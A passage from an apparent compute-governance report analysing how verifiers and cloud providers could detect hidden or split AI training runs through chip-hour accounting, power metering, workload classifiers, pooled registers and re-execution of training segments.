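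Most large providers own several generations of chips, and regulators tend to convert them all into one unit, usually the *H100-equivalent*. The conversion is exact for only one number format. A fleet might have 50,000 H100s and 50,000 older chips that are a third as fast at 16 bits and no faster at 8 bits. At 16 bits, each older chip counts as a third of an H100, and the fleet comes to about 66,700 H100-equivalents. At 8 bits, the H100s run twice as fast, so each older chip counts as only a sixth and the total falls to about 58,300. The difference of more than 8,000 is well above the 3,200 H100s that could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in three months.

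Differences in memory and in the connections between chips add further error, because two chips with the same peak speed can achieve quite different utilisation in the same job. Scher and colleagues accept this error because they consider speed the most important property. For an audit of one provider, it seems better to keep a separate total of chip-hours for each model of chip and convert to FLOP only at the end, once for each plausible number format.

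#### The utilisation to assume

Utilisation is the largest source of error. If the example provider's chips could reach 50 per cent instead of 40, its capacity would rise by 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly enough for another run of 10^26 FLOP. A verifier checking whether a hidden run would fit should assume the best utilisation a skilled developer could achieve, rather than the fleet's average, because the hidden run could be more efficient than the provider's ordinary jobs.

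Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50 per cent utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. At that rate, 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 28 million chip-hours, or 13 per cent of the example provider's quarter rather than 32 per cent. Shavit assumes that chips always run at their full 16-bit peak, which is even safer for 16-bit training but makes the capacity look far larger than any real job could use.

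### Showing that idle chips were idle

Few providers keep every chip busy, and the verifier can subtract the hours of any chips it is certain were off. Suppose the example provider says that 20,000 of its chips were off for the whole quarter. Subtracting their hours lowers its capacity from 3.1 × 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the claim is false, those chips could have done 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP that would not appear in the accounts.

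Metering electricity is the simplest check, because a chip can't compute without power. Scher and colleagues put the power draw of an H100 at 700 watts, so 20,000 busy ones would draw 14 MW, not counting the rest of the servers. A meter on the supply to their hall would show that immediately. Cooling provides a second check, since nearly all the electricity turns into heat. Water that warms by 10 °C has to flow at about 330 litres a second to carry away 14 MW. To pass busy chips off as idle, a provider would have to falsify both readings consistently.

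Chips that are switched on but idle are harder to check, because they still draw some power. If an idle chip draws 100 watts, the 20,000 chips together draw 2 MW. A hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, spread over the quarter, would use 3,200 of them and add about 1.9 MW. The hall's own meter would show almost twice the expected power. But on a single meter for a site that draws 100 MW, the same run would add only 2 per cent, and extra cooling in a warm week could add as much. The verifier therefore needs separate meters, which the provider cannot adjust, for the halls or rows that the provider declares idle.

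The readings must also cover the whole period. The 20,000 chips could reach 10^25 FLOP in only about two weeks at 40 per cent utilisation, so a gap of that length could conceal a run. Counters inside the chips could help to fill such gaps. O'Gara and colleagues list energy and clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's operations, as measures of how much work a chip has done. Modern GPUs already track many such quantities, but a verifier that distrusts the provider would need counters that the provider can't reset or falsify.

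If a hall drew no power, no chips ran there, but they may have been moved and be running elsewhere. The verifier therefore has to combine the meter readings with seals, cameras or repeated checks of serial numbers. Nuclear inspectors already work this way, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 surveillance cameras in place worldwide. The draft treaty also requires inspectors, or another approved method, to verify continuously that chips said to be off stay off.

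Power use is only a rough guide to how much computation a chip did while it was on. A chip can draw a lot of power while it waits for data from memory, and one that runs at a lower clock speed often uses less energy per operation. The readings can show that a hall used too little power for a large training run, but they can't give an exact FLOP count for a busy hall. Total power and heat also don't show whether busy chips were training a model, answering users' questions or simulating the weather.

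## Telling training from other work with the provider's own records

To find out what its busy chips were doing, a provider can start with records it already keeps for billing and maintenance. These don't contain customers' code or data, but they do show some of the differences in how training, inference and scientific simulation load chips and networks. Inferring the kind of job from such measurements is called *workload classification*.

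### What the measurements pick up

Besides chip-hours and power use, Heim and colleagues list records of the traffic between a cluster's servers and of the data that enters and leaves the cluster. Providers meter the latter because they sometimes charge for it. Inside each server, existing tools can measure how busy the chips are and how fast data moves to and from their memory. In interviews in late 2023 and early 2024, six commercial providers indicated that they often already collect such data and use it to optimize their services.

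Traffic between servers depends on how the developer divides the work. In a large training run, groups of chips process different parts of each batch and calculate separate corrections to the weights. They have to combine these corrections before the next step, or their copies of the model would diverge. For a model with 500 billion parameters stored in two bytes each, one set of corrections is about a terabyte, and the groups exchange data on that scale at every step. A chatbot service runs many copies of a finished model, which don't need to exchange data with each other. A climate simulation divides the atmosphere into blocks, and each chip mainly sends the values at the edges of its block to the chips handling the adjacent blocks.

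Traffic with the outside world also differs by type of work. A training run needs little contact with the internet once its data are in place. A chatbot receives questions and sends answers all day, with peaks when its users are awake. A simulation reads in its starting conditions and periodically writes out results.

Within the chip, the balance between arithmetic and memory access shifts during each training step. The chip first runs a batch of data through the model, then works backwards through the model to calculate corrections to the weights. Both phases keep the arithmetic units busy. Updating the weights then takes little arithmetic but a lot of reading and writing memory, so the chip's power draw dips briefly before the next step starts.

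Inference has no backward pass or weight update. It begins with *prefill*, in which the model processes the whole prompt at once and is limited by the speed of arithmetic. In the next phase, *decode*, the model generates its answer one token at a time. The chip has to fetch the weights from memory for every token, so memory speed becomes the limit. Many scientific simulations are also limited by memory speed, and they often use 64-bit numbers, which an H100 processes more than ten times as slowly as 16-bit ones.

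A provider can't tell training from inference by a job's total energy use alone. Training takes about three times as much energy per token as inference (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*), but the provider doesn't know how many tokens a job processed. A chatbot that handles three times as many tokens as a training run will use about as much energy.

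A snapshot of the balance between arithmetic and memory access isn't enough to identify training either. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, and 101 of them fell within the range typical of training. Prefill came especially close. A classifier therefore has to use changes in the readings over time.

### A rule with three thresholds

The simplest approach uses only the size and speed of a job. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a rule with three thresholds: C for the total number of operations, R for operations per second, and B for the bandwidth between servers. It works as follows:

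1. The provider identifies the customer and asks what the job is. If the customer declares it as training, the output is "training", and the rule stops there.
2. Otherwise, the provider estimates the job's total operations from the hardware and the time, divides by the duration to get the rate, and looks up the bandwidth.
3. If all three figures reach their thresholds, the output is "training".
4. If at least one does, the output is "potentially training", and someone should look into the job.
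5. If none does, the output is "non-training".

For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting C at 10^24. C has to be much lower than the legal threshold because a customer could divide a large run into many jobs. With C at 10^24, a customer would need more than 100 jobs to keep each one below it. The other two thresholds need no such margin, because rates and bandwidths, unlike operations, don't add up across jobs.

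The paper gives no figures for R and B. R should be low enough that anyone who stays below it would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model, by which time the field would have advanced. For a run of 10^26 FLOP over three years, R would be about 10^18 operations a second, or some 2,600 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. B should be close to the speed of the fastest connections between AI chips.

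The table applies the rule to three jobs whose customers have not declared them as training. The first trains a model on the 10,000 H100s rented for 100 days in the opening example. The second runs a chatbot on the same chips, and the third runs a climate simulation on a smaller cluster. The estimates assume 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent utilisation.

| | Pretraining run | Chatbot service | Climate simulation |
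|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and time | 10,000 H100s, 100 days | 10,000 H100s, 100 days | 2,000 H100s, 30 days |
| Total operations (C = 10^24) | 3.5 × 10^25, above | 3.5 × 10^25, above | 2.1 × 10^24, above |
| Operations per second (R = 10^18) | 4 × 10^18, above | 4 × 10^18, above | 8 × 10^17, below |
| Bandwidth between servers (B) | Above | Below | Above or below |
| Output | "Training" | "Potentially training" | "Potentially training" |

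The simulation exceeds C only because the provider counts the number of operations the chips could have done at 16 bits. The simulation used 64-bit numbers, so it probably performed far fewer operations.

The chatbot's classification depends on what the provider compares with B, which Seferis and Fist leave unclear. The table assumes the provider compares the traffic the job actually sends. If the provider instead compares the capacity of the connections the customer rents, the chatbot passes all three thresholds and is classified as "training", like the real training run. Measured traffic separates the two better, but B might then have to be well below the capacity of the connections, since a training run doesn't have to fill them all the time.

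Either way, the rule is very cautious, because the word "or" in the fourth step makes any sufficiently large job at least "potentially training", whatever it does. The verifier can therefore use the rule to select jobs for inspection, but not to clear the large ones. Suppose the provider with 100,000 chips from the last section uses 60 per cent of its capacity to run large chatbots. About 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP per quarter would then be "potentially training", nearly enough for two runs of 10^26 FLOP, and the verifier would still have to find out what those chips did.

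Seferis and Fist argue that false alarms are acceptable because only a few companies can afford frontier training. But a job reaches C after about 690,000 chip-hours, equivalent to running 80 H100s for a year. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs roughly $1.4 million, which many companies can afford. Even so, the number of alarms looks manageable for a threshold of 10^26. The provider with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours in a quarter, enough for at most about 310 jobs of that size.

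For the EU's threshold of 10^25, the same margin would put C at 10^23, which a single server with eight H100s reaches in a year. Up to 3,100 jobs of that size would fit into the quarter. Thresholds R and B flag more jobs, because a short job can pass either one without coming near C. Taken literally, the rule would flag a one-hour test on two servers if the test filled the connection between them.

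### What a customer can disguise

Seferis and Fist argue that a customer can disguise a training run only by adding activity, such as fake internet traffic or pointless calculations, and cannot reduce the computation, speed or bandwidth that the training needs. If they are right, no disguise can bring a job back below a threshold.

The argument is most convincing for total operations. The provider estimates these from the chips and hours on the invoice, and disguising training tends to make the invoice larger. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, disguised training as inference in four ways on an Nvidia H200, the successor to the H100. This cut the speed of training by 28 to 69 per cent, depending on the method and the model. With the same slowdown, a run of 10^25 FLOP would need between 9.7 and 23 million chip-hours instead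 of 6.9 million.

The provider's estimate can still be too low by a factor of about 2.5 if the customer trains with 8-bit numbers at 50 per cent utilisation. The margin between C and the legal threshold easily covers this error.

Customers can vary a training run's speed and bandwidth more than this argument implies. They can train on fewer chips for longer, which is why Seferis and Fist set R by the number of years a run would take. Seferis and Fist also cite experiments in which four servers with eight H100s each trained small language models with about 500 times less communication than usual. But because the test joins its conditions with "or", a large job with little traffic would still count as "potentially training", and reducing traffic would only make the label less certain.

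The argument doesn't hold for finer measurements, such as the rhythm of a chip's power draw, because customers can change these by slowing the training, interrupting it or mixing it with other work. When Rahman and Tajdari tested a classifier trained only on undisguised jobs, it recognised 6 per cent of the training under one disguise and none under another. Some disguises left traces in other measurements. On a desktop computer, several kept the main processor so busy that the machine drew 180 to 230 watts beyond the GPU's reported power, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work.

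A provider therefore has some measurements that are hard to disguise but can't distinguish a chatbot from a training run, and others that can distinguish them but are easier to disguise. It makes sense to use the first kind to find large jobs and the second to decide which of those to examine first.

### How well classifiers perform

Early research used jobs that nobody had tried to disguise. The MIT Supercloud dataset, published in 2022 as a challenge for classifiers, contains measurements from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. Heim and colleagues report that the best classifiers recognised which of ten model designs a job used with 95 per cent accuracy, but the task did not test whether they could tell if a job was training. They also warn that the researchers generated most of the labelled jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware. A 5 per cent error rate, they add, may be too high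 if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

#### Readings from the chip

Rahman and Tajdari's study comes closest to what a cloud provider could do today. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speeds. The recordings cover 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a newer data-centre chip than the H200. The runs included training AI models with up to 70 billion parameters, chatbots answering prompts, physics simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier, a *random forest*, combines the votes of 400 decision trees. On runs not used to build it, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It missed about 1 per cent of the training and wrongly labelled about 3 per cent of the other work as training.

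For a large provider, an error rate of 3 per cent is still a problem. If 100,000 chips run only inference and the errors are spread evenly, the classifier will wrongly flag about 3,000 chips at any moment. That is nearly as many as the 3,200 H100s that could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. The provider can reduce the problem by looking for groups of connected chips that the classifier flags for weeks, since chance errors will rarely form such a pattern. But if the classifier consistently misreads one customer's kind of inference, watching for longer won't help.

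The researchers also spent five rounds inventing new disguises and retraining the classifier on them, and it learned to recognise every disguise it had seen. A more realistic test left one of 20 families of disguise out of the training data at a time, and the classifier detected the missing family 92.2 per cent of the time on average. The worst result was 42.6 per cent, for a method designed with knowledge of how the classifier worked. This method mixed a lot of inference with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The weakness matters more for fine-tuning than for pretraining, because a developer can't easily build a new large model by adjusting so few weights.

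Disguised training was easier to detect when it ran on several GPUs, apparently because the communication between the chips revealed it. The detection rate was at least 99.6 per cent. This is encouraging, since a large run needs thousands of chips, but the largest machine in the tests had eight, and nobody has shown that the result holds for a cluster of 10,000.

These figures also assume that nobody has tampered with the readings. That is reasonable when a provider is monitoring a customer, as long as the provider controls the operating system and the customer controls only its own programs. But a regulator or foreign state that distrusts the provider can't assume this, because the provider could send old readings from a permitted job while running a hidden one. In that case, Rahman and Tajdari would require chips that protect and sign their own readings.

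#### Measuring the current from outside

A verifier could instead attach its own instrument to the power supply. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The brief drop in power during the weight update was the clearest sign of training.

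They added 680 recordings of disguised training and again tested the classifier on a disguise absent from its training data. The classifier recognised at least 99 per cent of the training for three of the four disguises. For the fourth, LoRA mixed with inference, it recognised between 48 and 88 per cent, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the drop raised this to at least 98 per cent.

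Such results may not carry over to new conditions. Kimpson took two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published and tested them on new recordings of an H200 running a much smaller model. The classifier trained on disguised jobs caught all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also labelled every recording of prefill as training. The one trained only on ordinary jobs mislabelled 2.4 per cent of the prefill, but completely missed one of the three runs. A chatbot that reads long documents does a lot of prefill, so the first classifier could raise false alarms almost constantly.

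Kimpson's own method needs no examples of training, because it learns what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. On the test day, it detected all 188 episodes of training that alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised no false alarms in about half an hour of declared decoding, but that is too short to establish a reliable false-alarm rate.

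An alarm from this method shows only that the chip did something undeclared, since undeclared non-AI work also set it off almost continuously. If the provider secretly trains a model while the verifier is making the reference recordings, the method can learn to treat that training as normal. In a separate check, a reference recorded over a few minutes on one day led to alarms during 29 per cent of the same work on other days. Keeping the recordings up to date could be a large task when hundreds of customers change their models and software all the time.

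#### Timing the answers to puzzles

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) assume that neither the server nor the GPU can be trusted, and they use no probe. They send the GPU a computational puzzle and time the answer, since a busy chip takes longer. On an Nvidia T4, an older and smaller chip, one type of puzzle took an average of 19 seconds when the chip was otherwise idle, 33 seconds alongside a small language model, and 52 seconds alongside a larger one.

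Another test fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and has the chip run calculations on the data at unpredictable times. If another job has pushed some of the data out of the chip's memory, the answer arrives noticeably late. These tests could help a provider show that chips it reports as idle were idle, but they can't show what a busy chip was doing. Monfared and colleagues ran them only alongside inference, not training, and give no error rates.

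### Why reinforcement learning blurs the classes

All these methods depend on training and inference being different jobs, but reinforcement learning includes both, because the model writes trial answers (inference) and is then trained on them. Writing an answer takes about a third as many operations as training on it, so if the developer trains once on every answer, a quarter of the operations are inference. If the developer trains on only one answer in ten, inference makes up 77 per cent.

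Inference's share of chip-hours is higher still, because decoding leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. Suppose utilisation is 10 per cent during decoding and 40 per cent during training. Inference then takes 57 per cent of the chip-hours if the developer trains on every answer, and 93 per cent if it trains on one in ten. A classifier could correctly label nearly all the chip-hours of such a run as inference, and the provider would leave most of the run out of its training total.

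None of the studies above tested reinforcement learning. The closest evidence comes from Rahman and Tajdari's tests of training diluted with 2 to 20 times as much inference on the same chips. A classifier not trained on this disguise still recognised 87 per cent of the disguised training on average. In reinforcement learning, however, a developer can put training and inference on separate groups of chips. The chips that generate answers then never perform a backward pass or a weight update. They do the same work as chips running a chatbot, so their power draw and memory use should look similar.

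The network records are more promising. The chips that generate the answers regularly need updated weights, and a full copy for a model with 500 billion parameters is about a terabyte. The answers also go to the scoring program and the training chips instead of to users on the internet. A provider could look for large groups of chips that seem to be doing inference, have little outside traffic, and repeatedly receive large transfers from a training job. Little outside traffic is not enough evidence by itself, because a company using a language model to analyse its own archive would also have little.

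If the provider finds such a link, it should count both groups of chips as one training run, as the strong claim requires. Synthetic data are harder to detect, because the model that writes them doesn't change and the customer can store the text for months before training on it. The provider would see what looks like an ordinary inference job, with no visible link to training. Even if a verifier later reran part of that job and confirmed which model wrote the text, it would still have to ask the customer what the text was for.

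## Adding up training split across accounts, sites and providers

A customer can avoid a reporting threshold for single jobs by splitting a training run into parts that each fall below it. This is called *compute structuring*, after a practice that bankers call structuring. American banks have to report transactions of more than $10,000 in any one day, and some customers responded by spreading their money over several accounts or several days, as Egan and Heim (2023) recount in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*.

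A $9,000 bank deposit keeps its value whatever happens to the rest of the money, but a fifth of a training run is of little use by itself. This helps the verifier, because the parts of a run have to pass data to each other at some point, either in sequence or in parallel. In sequence, one job trains the model part of the way and saves the weights, and the next job, perhaps under another account or at another provider, loads them and continues. Seferis and Fist consider this the easiest kind of structuring because the training itself hardly changes. In parallel, several jobs each train their own copy of the model on their own share of the data and regularly exchange updates.

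### Adding up a customer's jobs

The three-threshold rule from the last section judges one job at a time. Seferis and Fist add a second algorithm that looks at all the jobs of one customer:

1. List the customer's jobs and find the earliest start and the latest end.
2. Go through every time window between those two dates. In each window, gather the jobs that the first rule labelled "potentially training".
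3. Find the jobs that ran one after another. Add up their operations, and divide by their total duration to get a combined rate. If the sum reaches C or the rate reaches R, mark the customer "to-be-inspected".
4. Find the jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, D. Add up their operations and apply the same two tests.
5. Repeat the tests for combinations of sequential and parallel jobs.

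C rises from a hundredth of the legal threshold to the full threshold, for example 10^26 operations. R can stay at about 10^18 operations a second. For D, the paper suggests multiplying the size of a frontier model by the number of updates in its training, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude to be safe.

Anyone who builds this would have to correct two details. Step 1 lists only jobs that are running or booked, so the first part of a sequential run would drop off the list when it ended. The provider has to keep finished jobs on the list. Step 2, read literally, also leaves out jobs labeled "training", which belong in the sum.

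Step 3 adds up sequential jobs without evidence that they are part of the same training run. That seems right, because the only link between two such jobs may be a single transfer of the weights. But it also causes false alarms. For example, a company that runs a chatbot on 10,000 H100s reaches 10^26 operations in 290 days without training anything, and the algorithm marks it for inspection like any other customer of that size.

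### Five jobs at three providers

Suppose a customer splits a run into five jobs of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Providers A and B host two jobs each, and provider C hosts one. The run totals 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP, above the American threshold, but no provider hosts more than half the threshold. The table shows the run whole and split, again with H100s at 40 per cent utilisation.

| | In sequence | In parallel |
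|---|---|---|
| Chips per job | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Length of each job | 72 days | 362 days |
| Length of the whole run | 362 days | 362 days |
| Rate of each job (R = 10^18) | 4 × 10^18, above | 8 × 10^17, below |
| Operations at A, B and C | 5, 5 and 2.5 × 10^25 | 5, 5 and 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Operations in the pooled records | 1.25 × 10^26, above C | 1.25 × 10^26, above C |
| Evidence of a link between jobs | Not required | Data exchange above D |

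If the jobs run in sequence and the providers pool their records, the sum reaches 10^26 on day 289, at the end of the fourth job. If the customer booked the jobs in advance, the algorithm can flag the run before it starts. The rate test also flags the first job immediately, without pooling, but that flag only means that the customer rents more than about 2,600 H100s.

In the parallel version, provider C sees a single job below both the legal threshold and R, so it has no reason to flag the customer. If A and B noticed the data exchange, each could add its two jobs together, and the combined rate would exceed R. Only someone with all three providers' records can find the total of 1.25 × 10^26. Each provider can prove only its own share, because the rest of the run took place on other companies' chips.

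### Who the customer is

The algorithm starts from a customer's identity, so it fails if one customer can appear as several. Seferis and Fist assume that providers can identify their customers reliably. Under Egan and Heim's proposed scheme, a provider would collect a large customer's proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and the purpose of the work, and check these against government registers. It would also ask about anyone the customer sublets the chips to. Most importantly, it would have to identify the *beneficial owners*, the people who own at least 25 per cent of the company or have substantial control over it. Two companies with the same beneficial owner could then count as one customer.

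Shell companies are the obvious weakness, as they are in banking. But each job in the example takes 17 million chip-hours, which would cost about $35 million at $2 per chip-hour. A new company that spends that much without a clear source of money stands out, and Egan and Heim propose that providers treat unclear funding as a possible reason to report a customer to the government. They add that officials could investigate suspicious customers individually, because so few customers buy computation on this scale.

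In 2026, a verifier can't assume that providers have reliably identified their customers. Providers collect names, payment details and network addresses, but these show who pays, not necessarily who controls the customer's company. The American proposal for mandatory identity checks covered only foreign customers.

### A shared register

Seferis and Fist also assume that providers report large jobs to each other or to a regulator, and concede that this is "only partially implemented". None of the state laws or EU provisions described earlier requires cloud providers to do so. The providers already have the data, so the obstacles are mostly legal and political.

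Sharing usage data among competitors may conflict with antitrust law, so *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) suggests that the data flow only one way, from companies to the government. For customers approaching the threshold, it suggests *private set intersection*, a cryptographic method that lets two providers find the customers on both their lists without revealing the others. The basic form of this method finds the shared customers but doesn't add up their computation. A register held by a regulator could do both, and could identify each customer by a code instead of a legal name.

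The register would have to start far below the legal threshold. Heim and Egan recommend that each provider set warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of that threshold. In the example, A and B would reach the first warning only at the end of their second job, and C would never reach it. The floor of 10^24 FLOP from the strong claim would be a better starting point. Each entry would need the customer's code and beneficial owners, the dates, the type and number of chips, the estimated operations, and the amount of data that entered and left the job.

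Providers that train their own models would have to enter those jobs too, but they might not do so without a credible penalty. According to Egan and Heim, American regulators barely enforced the reporting rule for banks between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After one bank had to pay $500,000 in 1985, reports rose sharply, and customers tried much harder to avoid being reported.

### How many providers, and for how long

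Seferis and Fist expect fewer than ten providers to be capable of frontier training, which would make pooling easy to organise. That assumption looks doubtful at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP and very unlikely at the EU's threshold of 10^25. Finishing a run of 10^26 FLOP within 18 months takes about 5,300 H100s, and a run of 10^25 takes only 530. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, smaller companies and unknown owners hold 3.4 million AI chips, enough in principle for more than 600 clusters of the larger size. Seferis and Fist say the exact number of providers doesn't matter. It doesn't affect the arithmetic, but part of a run can go uncounted at any provider that stays out of the register.

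Their last assumption, which also underlies their choice of R, is that developers want to finish a frontier model within about 18 months. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a formula for the longest run that makes economic sense:

**T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)**

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, software efficiency and spending on AI. If they are high, a shorter run that starts later with better chips and more money does better than a long one. Rahman puts current growth at factors of 1.37, 3 and 3.5 a year. The natural logarithms of these factors are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25. They add up to about 2.67, so T is 0.375 years, or 4.5 months.

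Eighteen months is therefore more than long enough for a company that wants to lead the field. But a run of 10^25 FLOP that takes three years still exceeds the EU's reporting threshold, even if the model is mediocre by the time it is finished.

### Training over ordinary internet connections

Parallel structuring used to look impractical because ordinary training exchanges data after every step, and connections between distant sites are too slow for that. DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a method published in 2023, reduces the traffic. Each site trains its own full copy of the model for a fixed number of steps, then sends the other sites the change in its weights. All sites average these changes, apply the result, and start the next round from the same weights.

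*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes the best-documented large example, a model with 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join or leave during the run. The sites exchanged updates only once every 30 steps and compressed them heavily. From each block of 4,096 numbers, a site sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This took 64 × 14 = 896 bits per block. Sending the full block at 32 bits per number would have taken 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. Each site added the part it had not sent to later updates, so little information was lost.

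Together the two savings reduce traffic by a factor of 30 × 146, or about 4,400. Each site in this run sent about 2 gigabytes every 30 steps, instead of the 288 gigabytes after every step that full exchanges would require.

The model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. It did worse on some other tests, and Lidin and colleagues point out that the data and training methods also differed. The run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP (6 × parameters × tokens), or about a twentieth of the EU's threshold and a two-hundredth of the American one. Lidin and colleagues described it as the largest run of its kind at the time. Later work, such as *Agora* (July 2026), also deals with training over the internet.

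Seferis and Fist could draw only on much smaller experiments, with models of at most a billion parameters. They argued that parallel jobs would remain detectable because even a thousandth of the usual traffic is a lot of data, the data flows at regular intervals, and a training job normally exchanges almost nothing with the outside world. They also doubted that the method would work for large models, and expected every part of a split frontier run to be a large job itself.

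The doubt about model size has held up least well, although nobody has publicly shown a distributed run near a legal threshold. The argument about traffic still holds, but D has to be lower than the paper implies. Covenant-72B ran for more than 110,000 steps. A full exchange at every step would have come to about 32 petabytes per site, and dividing that by 1,000 gives a D of 32 terabytes. In the actual run, a site would have sent only about 7 terabytes. The run's updates also went through a cloud storage service, so a provider that counted only direct traffic between two jobs would have found none.

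Seferis and Fist say their algorithm fails when the parts of a training run exchange almost no data. Some models consist of many "experts", parts that specialise in different inputs, and a developer might train these separately and combine them at the end. Researchers have tried this only on a small scale. To guard against it, a verifier could add up the computation of all a customer's parallel jobs, whether or not they exchange data. This would cause few extra alarms at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, since few customers use that much computation. However, it would overstate the size of the largest run, because the total would include experiments and other development work. Egan and Heim estimate that this work can bring a developer's total to two to four times the computation of the training run itself.

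### How small the parts could be

Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates how much training a developer could do with its own hardware spread across many small sites. Each site has at most the computing power of 16 H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow without registration. The sites have ordinary 100-megabit internet connections, and training lasts up to 740 days. The 740-day limit comes from the same formula for T, using the much slower growth that Rahman expects under such a treaty.

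The model multiplies the number of operations performed by an efficiency factor that combines several losses. Training separately between exchanges reduces efficiency by 2 to 10 per cent, and compression reduces it by about 1 per cent. Averaging the updates of many sites causes a much larger loss, because each site changes the AI model in a slightly different direction. In some configurations, only 15 per cent of the value remains. Efficiency falls further if the AI model is too big for one site and must be divided among several. A separate adjustment applies when the memory at each site keeps the AI model too small for the amount of training it receives.

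| Target, after efficiency losses | Sites | Efficiency | Well-proportioned central run of equal quality | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 80% | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | 37% | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP | $31 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | 39% | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | $3.8 billion |

On these figures, a developer could realistically use small sites to avoid a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but they would be a very poor way to avoid one of 10^26 FLOP, because the developer would spend $3.8 billion on a model that a central cluster could match with a fifth of the computation. Reporting laws also count all the operations performed, including those lost to inefficiency, so the run in the second row would count as 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Any accounts would show correspondingly more chip-hours.

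The estimates are uncertain, especially those with the most sites, because Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 sites and 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated to thousands of sites. The number of sites needed also depends heavily on the time allowed. In six months, the 34 sites would complete only about a quarter of their run, so a developer who wanted to finish in that time would need at least four times as many.

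The developer owns these sites, so they are among the undeclared clusters that no cloud provider can rule out. If a customer rented the same chips, the provider would have a billing record for each one, but it could still miss the run if it classified the jobs before adding them up. Each of the 34 sites performs about 8 × 10^23 operations, below the first rule's C of 10^24, and its speed and traffic are low too. The rule would label all 34 jobs "non-training", and the second algorithm would never gather them. Lowering C to 10^23, as the EU's threshold requires, would catch these jobs but not the 4,706 smaller ones. A provider should therefore total each customer's chip-hours before classifying the jobs.

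For hardware outside the cloud, Rahman doubts that limiting internet speeds or having internet companies monitor traffic would help much. He recommends a chip register with location checks, which he rates as highly effective against companies and moderately effective against states, though existing chips mostly lack the necessary features. Rewards for whistleblowers could start right away. They would help because hundreds of sites need many people to install and maintain them, any of whom could report the operation. Rewards would be much less effective against a state.

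He also recommends inspections at short notice, financial investigations, and a change to the registration limit. The draft treaty measures a cluster only by its speed, so a site with slower chips and a lot of memory can hold a large model without registering. Rahman would add a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. He estimates that this would raise the cost of a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP by about half and force the developer to operate roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality.

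## Checking which model a declared training job produced

Once the provider has classified and added up its large jobs, the verifier has a list of those that customers declared as training. A false entry on this list can hide as much training as a missing one. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 100 days and declares that it used them to train one model with 500 billion parameters. If the chips spent half that time training a second model, that run used about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold. The invoice, the power readings and the classifier's output could all fit the false declaration.

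The main way to test a declaration is *re-execution*, which means repeating parts of the job from its training transcript. The transcript consists of the job's code, settings, data order and checkpoints. In a cloud, the customer has these and the provider normally has none of them, so the provider would have to require customers who rent chips for large jobs to keep a transcript. If large jobs are those above the strong claim's floor of 10^24 FLOP, this would affect at most about 310 jobs per quarter at a provider with 100,000 H100s.

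### From commitment to comparison

The procedure has five steps:

1. Before the job starts, the customer fixes the code, the settings, the data and the *random seed*, a number from which the program generates the starting weights and the order of the data. It gives the verifier a hash of all this.
2. During training, the program regularly saves a checkpoint, and the customer sends the verifier its hash.
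3. When the verifier has the hashes, it picks some segments at random. A segment is the stretch of training between two neighbouring checkpoints.
4. For each chosen segment, the customer loads the first checkpoint, the code and the data onto a cluster that both sides trust. Software there checks them against the hashes.
5. The cluster repeats the segment and compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint.

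The verifier must have the hashes before it chooses which segments to check, because a customer who knew the choice in advance would have to train only those segments honestly.

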